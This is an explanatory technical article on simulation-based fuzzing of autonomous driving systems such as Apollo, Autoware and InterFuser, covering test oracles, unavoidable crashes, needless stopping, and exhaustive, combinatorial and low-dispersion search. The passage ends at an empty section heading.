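# Search-based fuzzing of autonomous driving systems: exhaustive and targeted search, and what each can find

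## How driving software is tested in simulation

An autonomous driving system (ADS) is the software that drives a vehicle, from reading the sensors to steering and braking. Developers test it largely in simulators, because dangerous moments are so rare on real roads that encountering them takes an enormous number of miles. In a simulator, a tester can create such a moment by placing another car at a junction and choosing its speed, then let the software drive and check whether the two vehicles collide. Search-based fuzzing automates this work with a program that repeatedly changes the traffic situation, runs each version, and saves those in which the simulated vehicle crashes, breaks a traffic rule or comes close to doing so. These programs differ mainly in how they choose what to run next. An exhaustive search runs every version on a finite list, while a targeted search runs only those that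 a prediction or measurement indicates are likely to cause a failure.

### The software under test

Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, and Autoware, an open-source system from the Autoware Foundation, are modular, with separate programs for separate stages of driving. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes four of these modules. Perception takes camera images and LiDAR points (LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses) and outputs a box around each nearby object. Prediction estimates the path each object will probably follow. Planning computes a path for the vehicle toward its destination that avoids the other objects. Control turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The cycle repeats as the vehicle moves and the sensors take new readings.

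Errors travel along this chain in ways that make it hard to test the modules one by one. In *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022) used their fuzzer, DriveFuzz, to find an example in Autoware. The perception module measured the distance to an obstacle from the centre of the vehicle, and neither it nor the planning module accounted for the vehicle's size. This may never matter on a straight road, but in a turn the edge of the bumper hit the obstacle. Many other module errors do no harm, such as when perception misses a distant car that never comes near the vehicle's path. Wang and colleagues found that prediction errors at the 0.1-metre level led to a failure of the whole system about 1% of the time, against 45% at the one-metre level. The tests covered here therefore run the complete system, and their results are based on how the vehicle drives.

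An end-to-end system replaces most of the chain with a single neural network that turns sensor data into driving decisions. Chitta, Prakash and colleagues (2022) trained one such system, *TransFuser*, to imitate an expert driver, using images from three cameras and a LiDAR scan. It outputs four waypoints, which are points on the road that the vehicle should pass through next, and a conventional controller calculates the steering, throttle and brake needed to follow them.

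*Safety-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Using Interpretable Sensor Fusion Transformer* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces InterFuser, a driving system that is end-to-end only in a loose sense. Its network outputs ten waypoints, a map of the surrounding objects in one-metre cells, and an estimate of whether there is a red light, a stop sign or a junction ahead. A separate, hand-written safety controller forecasts where the mapped objects will go, caps the speed accordingly, and brakes hard if the light is not green. If InterFuser hits an oncoming car, the network may have missed the car, or the controller may have forecast its movement badly.

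The internal design of a driving system matters less to testers than one might expect. DriveFuzz needs no source code because it sets up the traffic and observes the vehicle's motion. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) applies one method to InterFuser, TransFuser and version 8 of Apollo. The age of the systems matters more. InterFuser and TransFuser each led the public leaderboard for the CARLA simulator when their papers appeared in 2022, and failure counts for them apply only to those two networks, not to driving software in general.

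### The simulators

CARLA is an open-source simulator built on the Unreal game engine. It renders what the cameras and LiDAR would pick up and computes how the vehicles move. Naziri and Stocco use version 0.9.10.1, the version on which Shao and colleagues developed InterFuser.

Older studies also used LG's SVL Simulator, which researchers usually call LGSVL. LG suspended active development on January 1, 2022, with no further releases or bug fixes planned for that year, and would not renew its Autoware Foundation membership, according to the foundation's minutes (2022). The lack of fixes matters because bugs in a simulator can affect test results. Of the 34 bugs that Kim and colleagues found in 2022, three were in CARLA. In one case, Autoware steered further and further left as the vehicle drifted off its path, but CARLA did not apply the commands properly. The vehicle ran into a building,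 and a tester who looked only at the collision would have blamed Autoware.

### One run, from the map to the verdict

A scenario is a type of traffic situation that a tester can run with many different values. One example is the unprotected left turn, in which the vehicle crosses the oncoming lane without a green arrow to hold back oncoming traffic. CARLA's leaderboard includes it as Scenario 8, and Naziri and Stocco use 19 routes for it on the Town10 city map. The software under test drives the ego vehicle. Every other road user is a non-player character (NPC) that follows the test's instructions. The only NPC in this scenario is an oncoming car.

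A test case specifies everything that the scenario leaves open. It sets the map and the route, which is a start and an end point or a series of waypoints between them. It also sets the initial state, meaning the positions, speeds and other properties of all road users when the simulation starts, and how the NPC behaves after that. Wang and colleagues describe the NPC's behaviour as a list of waypoints with a speed at each. DriveFuzz instead gives an NPC one of four styles of movement: obey the traffic rules, carry out a sequence of manoeuvres such as lane changes, drive in a straight line regardless of traffic, or stand still.

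To run the test case, DriveFuzz first opens the map in CARLA, sets the weather and places the NPC and the ego vehicle. It then launches the ADS, waits until all of its parts are ready, and gives it the destination. In each round of the test, CARLA produces the sensor data for the current instant, the ADS returns steering, throttle and brake commands, and CARLA advances the simulation by a small step. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) sets that step to 0.15 seconds, so ten seconds of driving take about 67 rounds. DriveFuzz ties the ADS to the simulator's time, so the ADS waits if rendering falls behind real time.

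The run ends when the ego vehicle reaches its destination or something goes wrong, and it produces a log. In the format that Wang and colleagues use, the log contains the position, outline, heading, speed and acceleration of every road user at each step, along with the outputs of the ADS's modules. A rule called an oracle decides whether the run passes or fails, either during the run or from the log afterwards.

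A tester has to run the drive to find out whether two cars will collide, because the ADS responds to what the sensors pick up at each step, and that can't be worked out from the initial state. Suppose an oncoming NPC car starts 60 metres from the point where the two paths cross and holds 12 metres per second. It gets there after 5 seconds. If the ego vehicle clears that point after 4.5 seconds, they miss each other by half a second. At 14 metres per second, the NPC arrives after 4.3 seconds and the cars collide, unless the ADS brakes, waits or speeds up.

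Even this small scene has many things to vary:

- the oncoming car's starting position, speed and steering
- its model, which changes its length and how fast it accelerates
- the ego vehicle's route and target speed
- the weather, for which DriveFuzz alone has eight settings, among them fog and the height of the sun
- slippery patches on the road
- further vehicles and pedestrians

Most studies pick a few of these and give each a range. Sorokin and colleagues describe a pedestrian crossing with three numbers: the ego vehicle's target speed, the pedestrian's speed, and the distance at which the pedestrian starts to walk. They describe a highway lane change with eleven.

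### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing comes from ordinary software testing. To test a program that opens image files, for example, a fuzzer changes some bytes in a valid image, feeds the result to the program and checks whether the program crashes. It then repeats this, building on the inputs that made the program run code that earlier inputs hadn't reached.

DriveFuzz applies this idea to driving. It starts from a seed, an existing test case from which it makes new ones. Kim and colleagues prepared 40 seeds, each a map and a route in sunny weather with no other traffic, and ran each once beforehand to check that the ADS could complete it. The fuzzer adds one element to the seed, such as a car, a pedestrian or a slippery patch, then makes several mutated versions of the result by changing positions, speeds, paths or the weather. It rejects physically impossible versions, such as those with two overlapping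 cars, and runs the rest in the simulator. If the oracle reports a failure, DriveFuzz saves the test case. If every version passes, it scores how badly the ego vehicle drove in each, based on signs such as hard braking and small gaps to other road users. It keeps the version with the worst driving, adds another element to it and repeats the process. After a set number of rounds without a failure, it moves on to a new seed.

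The loop is the same as for image files, but each test takes longer and failures are harder to detect. A fuzzer for a small program can try thousands of inputs a second on a single machine, so it doesn't matter if nearly all of them find nothing. When an image viewer reads memory that it should not touch, the operating system stops it, which is clearly a fault. When an ADS drives into another car, the software keeps running normally, so someone has to write the rule that decides whether a recorded drive counts as a failure.

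Ordinary fuzzers also use code coverage, keeping an input if it makes the program execute lines that no earlier input reached. Kim and colleagues tested this approach on Autoware over six hours of fuzzing. Coverage levelled off early at about 32% of the code, while the vehicle kept driving through new parts of the map and colliding and speeding in new ways. Much of the remaining code was for graphics and unused modules. Driving software executes much the same lines on different data, so code coverage is a poor measure of which situations a tester has tried.

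### Why runs are scarce

In 2022, a run in DriveFuzz took 150 seconds on average, and simulation took up 94% of that time. At that rate, one simulator completes 576 runs a day, fewer than a fast conventional fuzzer completes in a second. Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025) report in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* that the CARLA simulator tends to run slower than real time, and that their longest drive took over two hours to simulate a few minutes on the road.

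| Work | What ran | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2022 | Autoware and CARLA's built-in driver, in CARLA | 150 s |
| Foster and colleagues, 2025 | whole drives in CARLA | about 13 min |
| Naziri and Stocco, 2025 | clips of 6 s and 10 s in CARLA | 15 s and 30 s |
| Sorokin and colleagues, 2026 | Autoware Mini (a small version of Autoware) in CARLA | about 30 s |
| Sorokin and colleagues, 2026 | the motion planner FrenetiX in BeamNG.tech | 320 s |

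These figures come from different machines and lengths of drive, so they do not show a trend. All of them are far below thousands of tests a second, even on a 2026 set-up with a strong graphics card. In BeamNG.tech, a simulator with more detailed physics, six hours was enough for about 70 tests.

Most of those runs also end without a failure. Naziri and Stocco started from 120 routes in CARLA, all in situations meant to be difficult. InterFuser committed an infraction on 17 of them and TransFuser on 9. Steering the search toward danger helps, but when Sorokin and colleagues did so using only the detailed simulators, 60 to 80% of the runs still passed, even though the oracles also counted some close calls as failures.

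CARLA can give different results for the same test case. According to Foster and colleagues, pedestrians move at random even when the tester fixes the random-number settings, so a single pass or collision may not be conclusive. Naziri and Stocco therefore ran each of their experiments three times, which tripled the computation required.

More hardware can speed up testing to a point. Kim and colleagues, for example, ran four copies of CARLA in parallel. Simpler simulators also save time, but they can leave out what makes the software fail. Some skip the cameras and LiDAR, give the ADS the true positions of all objects, and use simplified equations for the vehicle's motion. In tests by Sorokin and colleagues, these simulators ran about two to four times as fast. But in a scenario where a slower car cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle, a search in the simple simulator ran about 612 tests per attempt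 and, over six attempts, produced no failure that CARLA confirmed. A search in CARLA ran 320 tests per attempt and found 129 failures on average. The simple simulator did better in a scenario with a crossing pedestrian, but still poorly, with 17 confirmed failures compared with 76 in CARLA.

*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that presented research methods to practitioners, reports that their infrastructure does not yet support large-scale, arbitrary simulation. Many of their scenarios come from recorded drives that testers cannot freely modify.

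A tester can therefore run a few hundred or a few thousand test cases, but there are far more to choose from. Ten values for each of four quantities in the left turn make 10,000 test cases, which would take three and a half days on one simulator at 30 seconds each. Adding fog or a second car would increase the number further. The tester can shorten the list until there is time to run every test case, or keep the long list and run only a selection, at the risk of choosing badly.

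## What counts as a failure of the driving software

Because the oracle decides whether a run passes, a search can find only the failures that its oracle detects. If the ego vehicle drives through a red light at an empty junction and the oracle checks only for collisions, the run passes and the fuzzer drops the test case. Even an exhaustive search with this oracle would execute every such violation on its list and report none of them. A collision oracle may also report a failure when the software did nothing wrong, for example when another car hits the ego vehicle from behind at a stop line.

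### Collisions and traffic rules

Even a collision needs a definition. In *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software* (2023), Huai, Chen and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0 with a fuzzer named DoppelTest. Its collision oracle reports a failure when the distance between the ego vehicle and another road user falls to zero while the ego vehicle is moving. It therefore doesn't report a failure when another car hits a stationary ego vehicle, but it does when a pedestrian walks into an ego vehicle that is creeping forward. The pedestrian case occurred 42 times in their experiments, and they excluded those 42 failures after checking every failure by hand.

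A tester can also use the simulator's own collision detector, but *ICSFuzz* (2024) reports that these detectors miss some collisions. A search could therefore steer the ego vehicle into a crash and still record a pass. Testers can avoid relying on the detector by recomputing the distances from the logged positions, as DoppelTest does.

Other oracles check whether the vehicle obeys traffic rules. *DriveFuzz* checked for both traffic violations and collisions in 2022. DoppelTest has one oracle for red lights and one for stop signs. The stop-sign oracle requires the ego vehicle to reach a speed of exactly zero within a set distance of the line. Apollo often slowed to about 0.2 metres per second and rolled across, which accounts for 33 of the 123 failures that Huai and colleagues attributed to it. If the oracle had counted any speed below 0.3 metres per second as a stop, the same software would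 probably have passed in those 33 cases.

Traffic law doesn't always make clear whether a manoeuvre counts as a failure. In one run, Apollo braked for a yellow light and came to rest on the stop line. Because its front had already passed the line, it no longer took the signal into account and completed its left turn on red. The written law did not specify where a vehicle may stand when the light changes, so Huai and colleagues asked a police officer, who confirmed that the manoeuvre would earn a citation.

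Priority rules are harder to check than red-light rules, because the oracle needs information about which lane has the right of way and where each vehicle is relative to it. According to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025), the programming interfaces of CARLA and LGSVL often don't provide this information, and most test methods check only simple rules or none. Exceptions include LawBreaker, a fuzzer that tests driving systems against traffic laws written as logical formulas.

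Some oracles also count dangerous situations without a crash as failures. For example, a tester can set a minimum time to collision and count anything below it as a failure. Time to collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it closes, so a 10-metre gap that closes at 5 metres per second leaves 2 seconds. Such an oracle catches close calls that a collision oracle would pass, but its verdict depends on an estimate of what might have happened.

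### Needless stopping

One weakness of safety tests is that an ADS that never moves will satisfy every oracle described so far, unless another vehicle hits it. When Li and colleagues tested eight driving systems, Apollo did not merge in 12.7% of the yield-sign test cases, although it could have done so safely. Autoware failed to change lanes from any of the four initial states they tried, however much room it had.

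An oracle for this kind of failure has to distinguish a needless stop from a sensible one. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) treats needless stops as a security problem, in which an attacker immobilises a self-driving taxi by leaving harmless objects beside the road. It introduces PlanFuzz, a fuzzer for finding planning code that makes this possible. PlanFuzz's oracle, called a planning invariant, specifies a driving situation, limits on where the surrounding objects may be, and the behaviour the planner should maintain while the objects stay within those limits. For an ego vehicle following its lane, the limits require, among other things, that all static objects be outside the lane, and the vehicle should keep driving. The run fails if the vehicle stops while the objects are within the limits.

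PlanFuzz starts from the recorded inputs of a normal drive in LGSVL and adds objects at random positions, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians or other vehicles. If an object breaks one of the limits, PlanFuzz moves it to the nearest position that satisfies them, so a box in the lane ends up just outside it. It gives moving objects trajectories that show no intention of entering the ego vehicle's path. PlanFuzz then runs the planning code on the altered scene, giving it the exact position and size of every object, and checks whether the code reaches a line that orders a stop or abandons the intended manoeuvre. A developer has to mark those lines beforehand, which took Wan and colleagues less than an hour.

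For example, PlanFuzz found a flaw in how Apollo 5.0 checks whether a lane is blocked. Apollo drives on only if the free width of the lane is at least the width of the car, which it sets at 2.11 metres. It also keeps a buffer of 0.4 metres from every static object. If a lane is 2.7 metres wide, the minimum in urban areas, and there is a box just outside each edge, the two buffers reduce the free width to 2.7 − 0.8 = 1.9 metres. Apollo then treats the lane as blocked and, on a single-lane road, stops permanently even though the lane is empty. Two boxes placed this way can block any lane narrower than 2.91 metres.

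The planner's output does little to guide a fuzzer to such a spot, because it stays at "drive" until the boxes are exactly where they cause a stop. PlanFuzz therefore also measures how close each comparison in the code is to triggering the stop. In this example, it measures the difference between the free width and the car's width, which shrinks as a box approaches the lane.

Wan and colleagues found nine flaws, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware, and confirmed that the Apollo flaws were still present in version 6.0, the latest at the time. PlanFuzz needed 46 seconds on average to find one. Without the measurement of closeness it took 208 seconds, and a general-purpose fuzzer found none of the nine in 24 hours. The flaws involve quite ordinary objects:

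- Bicycles parked off the road, within 5 metres of the centre of a lane, can keep Apollo waiting indefinitely at a four-way stop because it treats them as traffic that arrived first.
- A car that follows Apollo closely can prevent it from changing lanes, even when the next lane is empty.
- Autoware keeps a buffer of 1.2 metres. In a full simulation, it stopped about 10 metres before two boxes beside the lane and was still there half an hour later.

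They also manually drove a real car past a cardboard box and a trash can placed beside a 3.5-metre-wide lane, then fed the recorded LiDAR data to Autoware. Its planner decided to stop in every frame.

Only one of the nine flaws looks like a coding error. The others come from cautious settings, which are difficult to call wrong in isolation. In the narrow lane, the car would have about 30 centimetres to spare on each side, and a human driver would slow down there too, but Apollo is at fault because it never continues. Wan and colleagues warn that a smaller buffer could compromise safety, so a developer who changes it also needs a collision oracle to check whether the vehicle now hits things it used to avoid.

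### Crashes that braking cannot prevent

A collision oracle can also report a failure when the driving software could not have avoided the crash. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when an NPC vehicle cuts in two metres ahead and stops instantly. Simulated cars can sometimes do this, although it is physically impossible. Huai and colleagues describe an older simulator in which an obstacle told to go from 5 to 10 metres per second does so instantly.

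The distance that the ego vehicle needs to stop has two parts. It travels at full speed until the brakes take effect, and then slows to a halt:

stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, the ego vehicle travels 10 metres before it starts to brake and 25 metres while braking, or 35 metres in all. It covers the two-metre gap in a tenth of a second. If the NPC stops instantly less than 35 metres ahead, braking cannot prevent the crash, so the crash alone is not evidence of a fault in the software.

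The limit depends on what the NPC does next. If it keeps moving at a constant speed, only the difference between the two speeds matters. If it brakes normally, its own stopping distance gives the ego vehicle extra room.

| The NPC after cutting in | Smallest gap at which braking prevents a crash |
|---|---|
| stops dead | 35 m |
| brakes from 12 m/s at 8 m/s² | 26 m |
| brakes from 20 m/s at 8 m/s² | 10 m |
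| continues at 12 m/s | 8 m |
| continues at 20 m/s | any gap |

A tester therefore can't use one fixed minimum gap to reject test cases. With a gap of two metres, the crash is unavoidable in the first four rows, but there is no crash in the last row.

The tester should set the reaction time to what a good system would need. Using the time that the ADS actually takes would excuse crashes caused by slow software. At 1.5 seconds, for example, the limit for an NPC that stops instantly rises to 55 metres, so a crash at 50 metres no longer counts as a failure. The formula also covers only braking in a straight line. The ego vehicle might have been able to swerve into a free lane, or to slow down earlier if the NPC was already drifting towards its lane.

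A collision oracle gives the same verdict whether or not the ADS brakes before an unavoidable crash, but a tester can still learn the difference from the impact speed. If an NPC stops dead 20 metres ahead and the ego vehicle has 10 metres left for braking, it hits the NPC at about 15.5 metres per second, compared with 20 metres per second if the ADS never brakes.

### False rejection and false acceptance

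Li and colleagues call it a false rejection when a test fails an ADS for a situation that the vehicle cannot handle within its nominal capabilities. Their broad definition of nominal conditions includes working brakes and steering, clear road markings, and other road users who all obey the traffic rules. Under this definition, a crash with a car that runs a stop sign should not count against the ADS, which may assume that the other car will stop.

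False acceptance is the reverse, where the system passes a test by luck or because the oracle accepts too much. One example is a merge in which the ego vehicle and another car approach the merge point at the same constant speed. They collide only if both are within a distance *d* of that point at the same time, which happens when their starting distances differ by no more than 2*d*, or 10 metres if *d* is 5 metres. In every other case the ego vehicle can pass the test without reacting to the other car. If a tester draws both starting distances at random between 0 and 100 metres, an ADS that ignores all traffic would pass 81% of the test cases this way. A useful test therefore requires the ego vehicle to change its speed to avoid a failure.

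Their main charge concerns false rejection. Most methods that search for critical situations, they argue, push the NPCs to extremes without checking whether the ego vehicle has any safe way out. In support, they collect counts from several analyses of simulated crashes:

| How the test cases came about | Crashes | Not the fault of the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer, whose NPCs react to the ego vehicle | 192 | 151 (79%) |
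| DriveFuzz, whose NPCs follow set paths | 31 | 10 (32%) |
| CARLA leaderboard, random initial states | 104 | 25 (24%) |
| NPCs trained by reinforcement learning | 256 to 290 | 5.9 to 36.7% |
| random NPCs at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Huai and colleagues built that generator themselves as a crude baseline for DoppelTest. Its NPCs ignored traffic rules and other road users, and in 1,097 of the crashes an NPC hit the ego vehicle from behind. The published fuzzers did better, but the driving software was still not at fault in nearly four in five of AV-Fuzzer's crashes.

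These counts also measure fault, which is different from whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash. A driver who runs a stop sign is at fault, but if the ego vehicle has a clear view and 60 metres to spare, it should brake. The share of unavoidable crashes may therefore be smaller than the table suggests. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, tests such cases. In *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe scenarios in which another road user starts the conflict and the vehicle has to take urgent evasive action. They point out that a system at this level of automation drives without immediate human intervention, so it has to handle the other driver's mistake itself. A tester who strictly applies the nominal conditions of Li and colleagues would discard many of these scenarios.

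### Keeping unfair crashes out of the search

In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Li and colleagues propose calculating in advance whether the ego vehicle has at least one safe course of action from the initial state. They call a test case realistic only if it does. They restrict the tests to situations in which the ego vehicle has to give way, so that the NPCs can follow fixed paths and need only obey the rules. At a junction, the ego vehicle can safely wait if it has room to stop before the paths cross, or go if it can reach the crossing point before the other car and then stop behind any vehicle ahead.

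Suppose the ego vehicle needs 3 seconds to reach the crossing point and the other car approaches at the speed limit of 15 metres per second. The ego vehicle can go safely only if the other car starts at least 45 metres from that point. If the ego vehicle arrives at 8 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it also needs 8 metres of free road beyond the crossing point to stop. If either distance is shorter, it has to wait.

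Under these conditions, seven of the eight systems that Li and colleagues tested in 2025 still failed at junctions with yield signs, going when they should have waited in 47.5 to 71.5% of the test cases. These rates don't carry over to everyday driving, because the test cases cluster around the point where going becomes safe. But they show that these systems' failures aren't just a result of unfair tests. The method is limited because it needs measurements of how each vehicle accelerates and brakes, handles one conflict at a time, and leaves out every NPC that breaks a rule.

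In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020), Calò, Arcaini and colleagues treat a crash as avoidable, and the original configuration of the driving system as at fault, if they can find a different configuration that prevents the crash in simulation. Their first method searched for a crash and then for a configuration that prevents it. This often wasted effort, because the first search could end with crashes so severe that no configuration helped. Searching for the crash and the configuration together found more avoidable crashes, even in cases where the sequential search found none.

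This method makes few assumptions about physics or blame, but the second search needs additional runs, which are scarce. It also compares the software only with other configurations of itself, so if they all share a fault, none avoids the crash and the tester wrongly sets it aside as unavoidable. A configuration may also avoid the crash just by driving slowly everywhere, which would fail a test for needless caution. A more general standard is still under development. Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, write that existing studies often lack a principled way to separate avoidable from unavoidable crashes, and offer formal benchmarks for doing so.

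DoppelTest instead replaces the reckless NPC drivers with copies of Apollo, one for each car, so if two cars collide, at least one copy has made a mistake. In 240 hours on a map of a real street in Sunnyvale, California, DoppelTest produced 165 scenarios with violations. Huai and colleagues attributed 123 of them to Apollo and sorted these into eight types of bug. In the same amount of time, the crude generator with constant-speed NPCs produced 1,109 crashes, none of which were Apollo's fault.

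Some of the bugs appear only when several capable drivers interact. In one run, a car moved into the oncoming lane to pass a stopped vehicle, then halted on the centre line to yield to an approaching car. The approaching car was blocked, tried to go around, and got stuck on the line as well. By then the stopped vehicle had started driving again, and the first car hit it while returning to its lane. An NPC on a fixed path would not have reacted when the first car halted.

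DoppelTest's design also limits what it can test. It gives each copy of Apollo the exact positions of the others, so it cannot find perception errors. Li and colleagues add that all its cars start from a standstill, so it omits scenarios that begin with the ego vehicle already at speed. The other cars can only make mistakes that Apollo makes, so if Apollo never runs a stop sign at full speed, DoppelTest cannot test how it responds to a driver who does. Pedestrians still follow fixed paths, and they account for all 42 of the excluded crashes. Those crashes are 34% of the collisions DoppelTest found, about the same share as in the count for DriveFuzz.

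Limiting the size of each mutation is a safeguard that takes less work. For example, in one seed an NPC cuts in 12 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and drives 8 metres per second slower. On the earlier assumptions, the ego vehicle needs a gap of 8 metres to avoid a crash. If the fuzzer may slow the NPC by at most another 1 metre per second, the required gap grows to 9.6 metres, and the crash is still avoidable. With a seed gap of 9 metres, the same change would make it unavoidable. The limit also has to apply to the total change from the seed, since ten permitted steps would otherwise add up to 10 metres per second. Small mutations keep the NPC's behaviour close to that of the original drive, but they also confine the search to similar situations, so it will miss faults that only appear in very different ones.

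## What exhaustive search means in a continuous test space

Small mutations leave most of the test space untouched, but running every possible test case is impossible because speeds and positions are continuous. Even a single scenario has infinitely many variations, as *Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios* (2021) points out. An "exhaustive" search therefore runs every test case in a finite set that the tester has chosen, and it finds a failure only if one of those test cases triggers it.

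*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of search methods, describes two ways to get a finite set of test cases. Testers with a database of recorded drives can run every test case it yields. Otherwise, they pick several values for each continuous parameter and run every combination, which makes a full grid.

### The cost of a full grid

The number of runs in a full grid is the product of the number of values tested for each parameter. The unprotected left turn has six parameters: the oncoming car's starting position, speed and steering, the ego vehicle's target speed, fog density and sun height. Testing ten values of each takes one million runs. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) reports that CARLA took 20 to 25 seconds to simulate a 30-second drive with graphical rendering turned off. At 22.5 seconds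 per run, one simulator would take about 260 days to complete the grid.

| Parameters with ten values each | Runs | One simulator | 100 simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 2.6 days | 38 minutes |
| 6 | 1 million | 260 days | 2.6 days |
| 8 | 100 million | 71 years | 260 days |
| 10 | 10 billion | 7,100 years | 71 years |

A faster set-up changes these times less than one more parameter does. In *CORTEX-AVD*, Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) ran 36,000 CARLA simulations in about 135 hours, or 13.5 seconds each. The six-parameter grid would still take 156 days at that speed. Halving the distance between neighbouring values on the grid turns ten values per parameter into 19 and one million runs into 47 million, which would take about 34 years at 22.5 seconds each.

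These grids cover only quantities that the tester sets once per run. If the NPCs can also choose manoeuvres during the run, the number of tests grows much faster. Suppose three NPCs each choose among five manoeuvres, such as braking or changing lanes, at ten moments. That makes 30 choices with five options each, or 5³⁰ ≈ 9.3 × 10²⁰ possible combinations from a single initial state. A million simulators would need about 660 million years to run them all.

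The advantage of exhaustive search is that the tester doesn't have to predict where the failures lie. *ANTI-CARLA* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022) classifies grid search as a passive method because it ignores earlier results when it picks the next run. A wrong prediction therefore can't make it skip a failing test on the list.

An exhaustive search of a grid can still miss a failure between two grid points. The Apollo flaw involving two boxes beside a narrow lane shows how small a failing region can be. With the settings that Wan and colleagues reported, Apollo stops in a 2.7-metre lane only if the distances from the two boxes to the edges of the lane add up to less than 21 centimetres. If a tester varies both distances from 0 to 2 metres, the failing cases make up about 0.55% of the test space. A grid of ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 2 metres for each distance reveals the flaw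 in only one of its 100 runs, the one with both boxes right at the edge. Running every test case on a grid from 0.2 to 2 metres in steps of 0.2 does not reveal it.

### Covering combinations of a few parameters

Combinatorial testing shortens the list by covering combinations of only a few parameters at a time instead of all of them. In *t*-way testing, every combination of values of any *t* parameters appears in at least one test case. For *t* = 2, each of the ten speeds has to appear with each of the ten starting positions, each speed with each fog density, and so on for all 15 pairs of parameters. That makes 15 × 100 = 1,500 combinations. One run covers 15 of them, one for each pair of parameters, so the list needs at least 100 runs. Real lists are somewhat longer because it is rarely possible to choose runs that never repeat a combination.

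| *t*, for six parameters with ten values | Fewest possible runs | Time at 22.5 s a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 100 | 38 minutes |
| 3 | 1,000 | 6 hours |
| 4 | 10,000 | 2.6 days |
| 5 | 100,000 | 26 days |
| 6 (the full grid) | 1,000,000 | 260 days |

A two-way list can miss any failure that needs three particular values. Suppose the ego vehicle hits the oncoming car only in the densest fog, at the highest speed and from the nearest starting position. The list includes each pair of these values, but may not include all three together. These three parameters have 1,000 combinations, and 100 runs can include at most a tenth of them.

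But failures often extend over neighbouring values, which makes them easier to find. If this failure occurs at three adjacent values of each parameter, 27 of the 1,000 combinations fail, and 100 random runs would miss all 27 only about 6% of the time. A short list of tests therefore mainly misses failures that need several parameters to fall within narrow limits.

Random choice also gives a simple way to build a t-way list. Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues (2019), in *Paracosm*, give a formula for *N* parameters that each have two values. To cover every combination of any *t* of them with probability at least 1 − *δ*, it is enough to draw this many random test cases:

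2^*t* × (*t* ln *N* − ln *δ*)

For 20 parameters, *t* = 3 and a 1% risk of a gap, the formula gives 109 test cases. The full list would have 1,048,576.

Some combinations on such a list may be impossible, such as an oncoming car on a one-way road. *ComOpT* (2021) uses constraints to rule these out. It applies t-way testing to abstract descriptions of scenarios, to argue that these descriptions cover the conditions the vehicle was designed for. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports that the method found many failures in Apollo.

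This also makes the 30 NPC choices manageable. A list that covers every pair of choices needs at least 25 runs, and one that covers every group of four needs at least 625. But both lists can still miss a crash that follows from eight particular choices in a row.

### Leaving no large gaps

T-way testing needs a fixed set of values for each parameter. For continuous parameters, Paracosm instead measures how large a gap the tests leave. Majumdar and colleagues scale each parameter to run from 0 to 1, then look for the largest box that contains no test point. The sides of the box must be parallel to the axes. They call its volume the dispersion:

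dispersion(*A*) = sup { vol(*B*) : *B* ∩ *A* = ∅ }

*A* is the set of test points, *B* is any such box, vol(*B*) is the share of the test space that it fills, and sup is the largest value that these shares reach or approach. Lower dispersion means better coverage of the test space, but not necessarily of the failures in it.

Paracosm picks its test points from a Halton sequence, which keeps dividing the largest gaps. In one test, a pedestrian walks at 2 to 10 metres per second and steps out when the ego vehicle is 30 to 60 metres away. For the speed, the sequence takes the middle of the range, then the quarter points, then the eighths, which gives 6, 4, 8, 3, 7 metres per second and so on. For the distance, it divides the range into thirds, then ninths, which gives 40, 50, 33.3, 43.3 metres and so on. The first two test cases are therefore 6 metres per second at 40 metres and 4 metres per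 second at 50 metres.

After 100 Halton tests, the largest empty box filled 4.1% of the test space, compared with 9.2% after 100 random tests. Majumdar and colleagues had trained the driving network only with pedestrians walking at 1 metre per second. It hit the pedestrian in 10% of the Halton tests and 7% of the random ones, a difference of three crashes that could easily be due to chance. Halton points reliably leave smaller gaps than random points, but the experiment is too small to show that they find more failures.

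A grid does badly on this measure. If a tester uses the same 100 runs to combine ten speeds with ten distances, the strip between two neighbouring speeds is empty across the whole range of distances. That strip fills a ninth of the test space, so the dispersion is 0.11, higher than for the random tests. The six-parameter grid with a million runs has the same dispersion because it still includes only ten speeds, whereas 100 Halton points include 100. If the software fails only in a narrow band between two of the grid's speeds, all one million runs miss the failure.

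A tester who knows how large a box fits inside a failing region can also use dispersion to guarantee that a search will hit the region. For the two boxes beside the lane, the largest box that fits inside the failing region fills about 0.28% of the test space. Once the dispersion is lower than that, at least one test must land in the region. If dispersion keeps falling in inverse proportion to the number of tests, as it roughly does for Halton points, guaranteeing a hit takes about 1,500 runs. Random tests would hit the region after about 180 runs on average, but with no guarantee. However, a tester doesn't know the size of a failing region before finding it, and the guarantee doesn't cover smaller regions.

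### Counting coverage by volume

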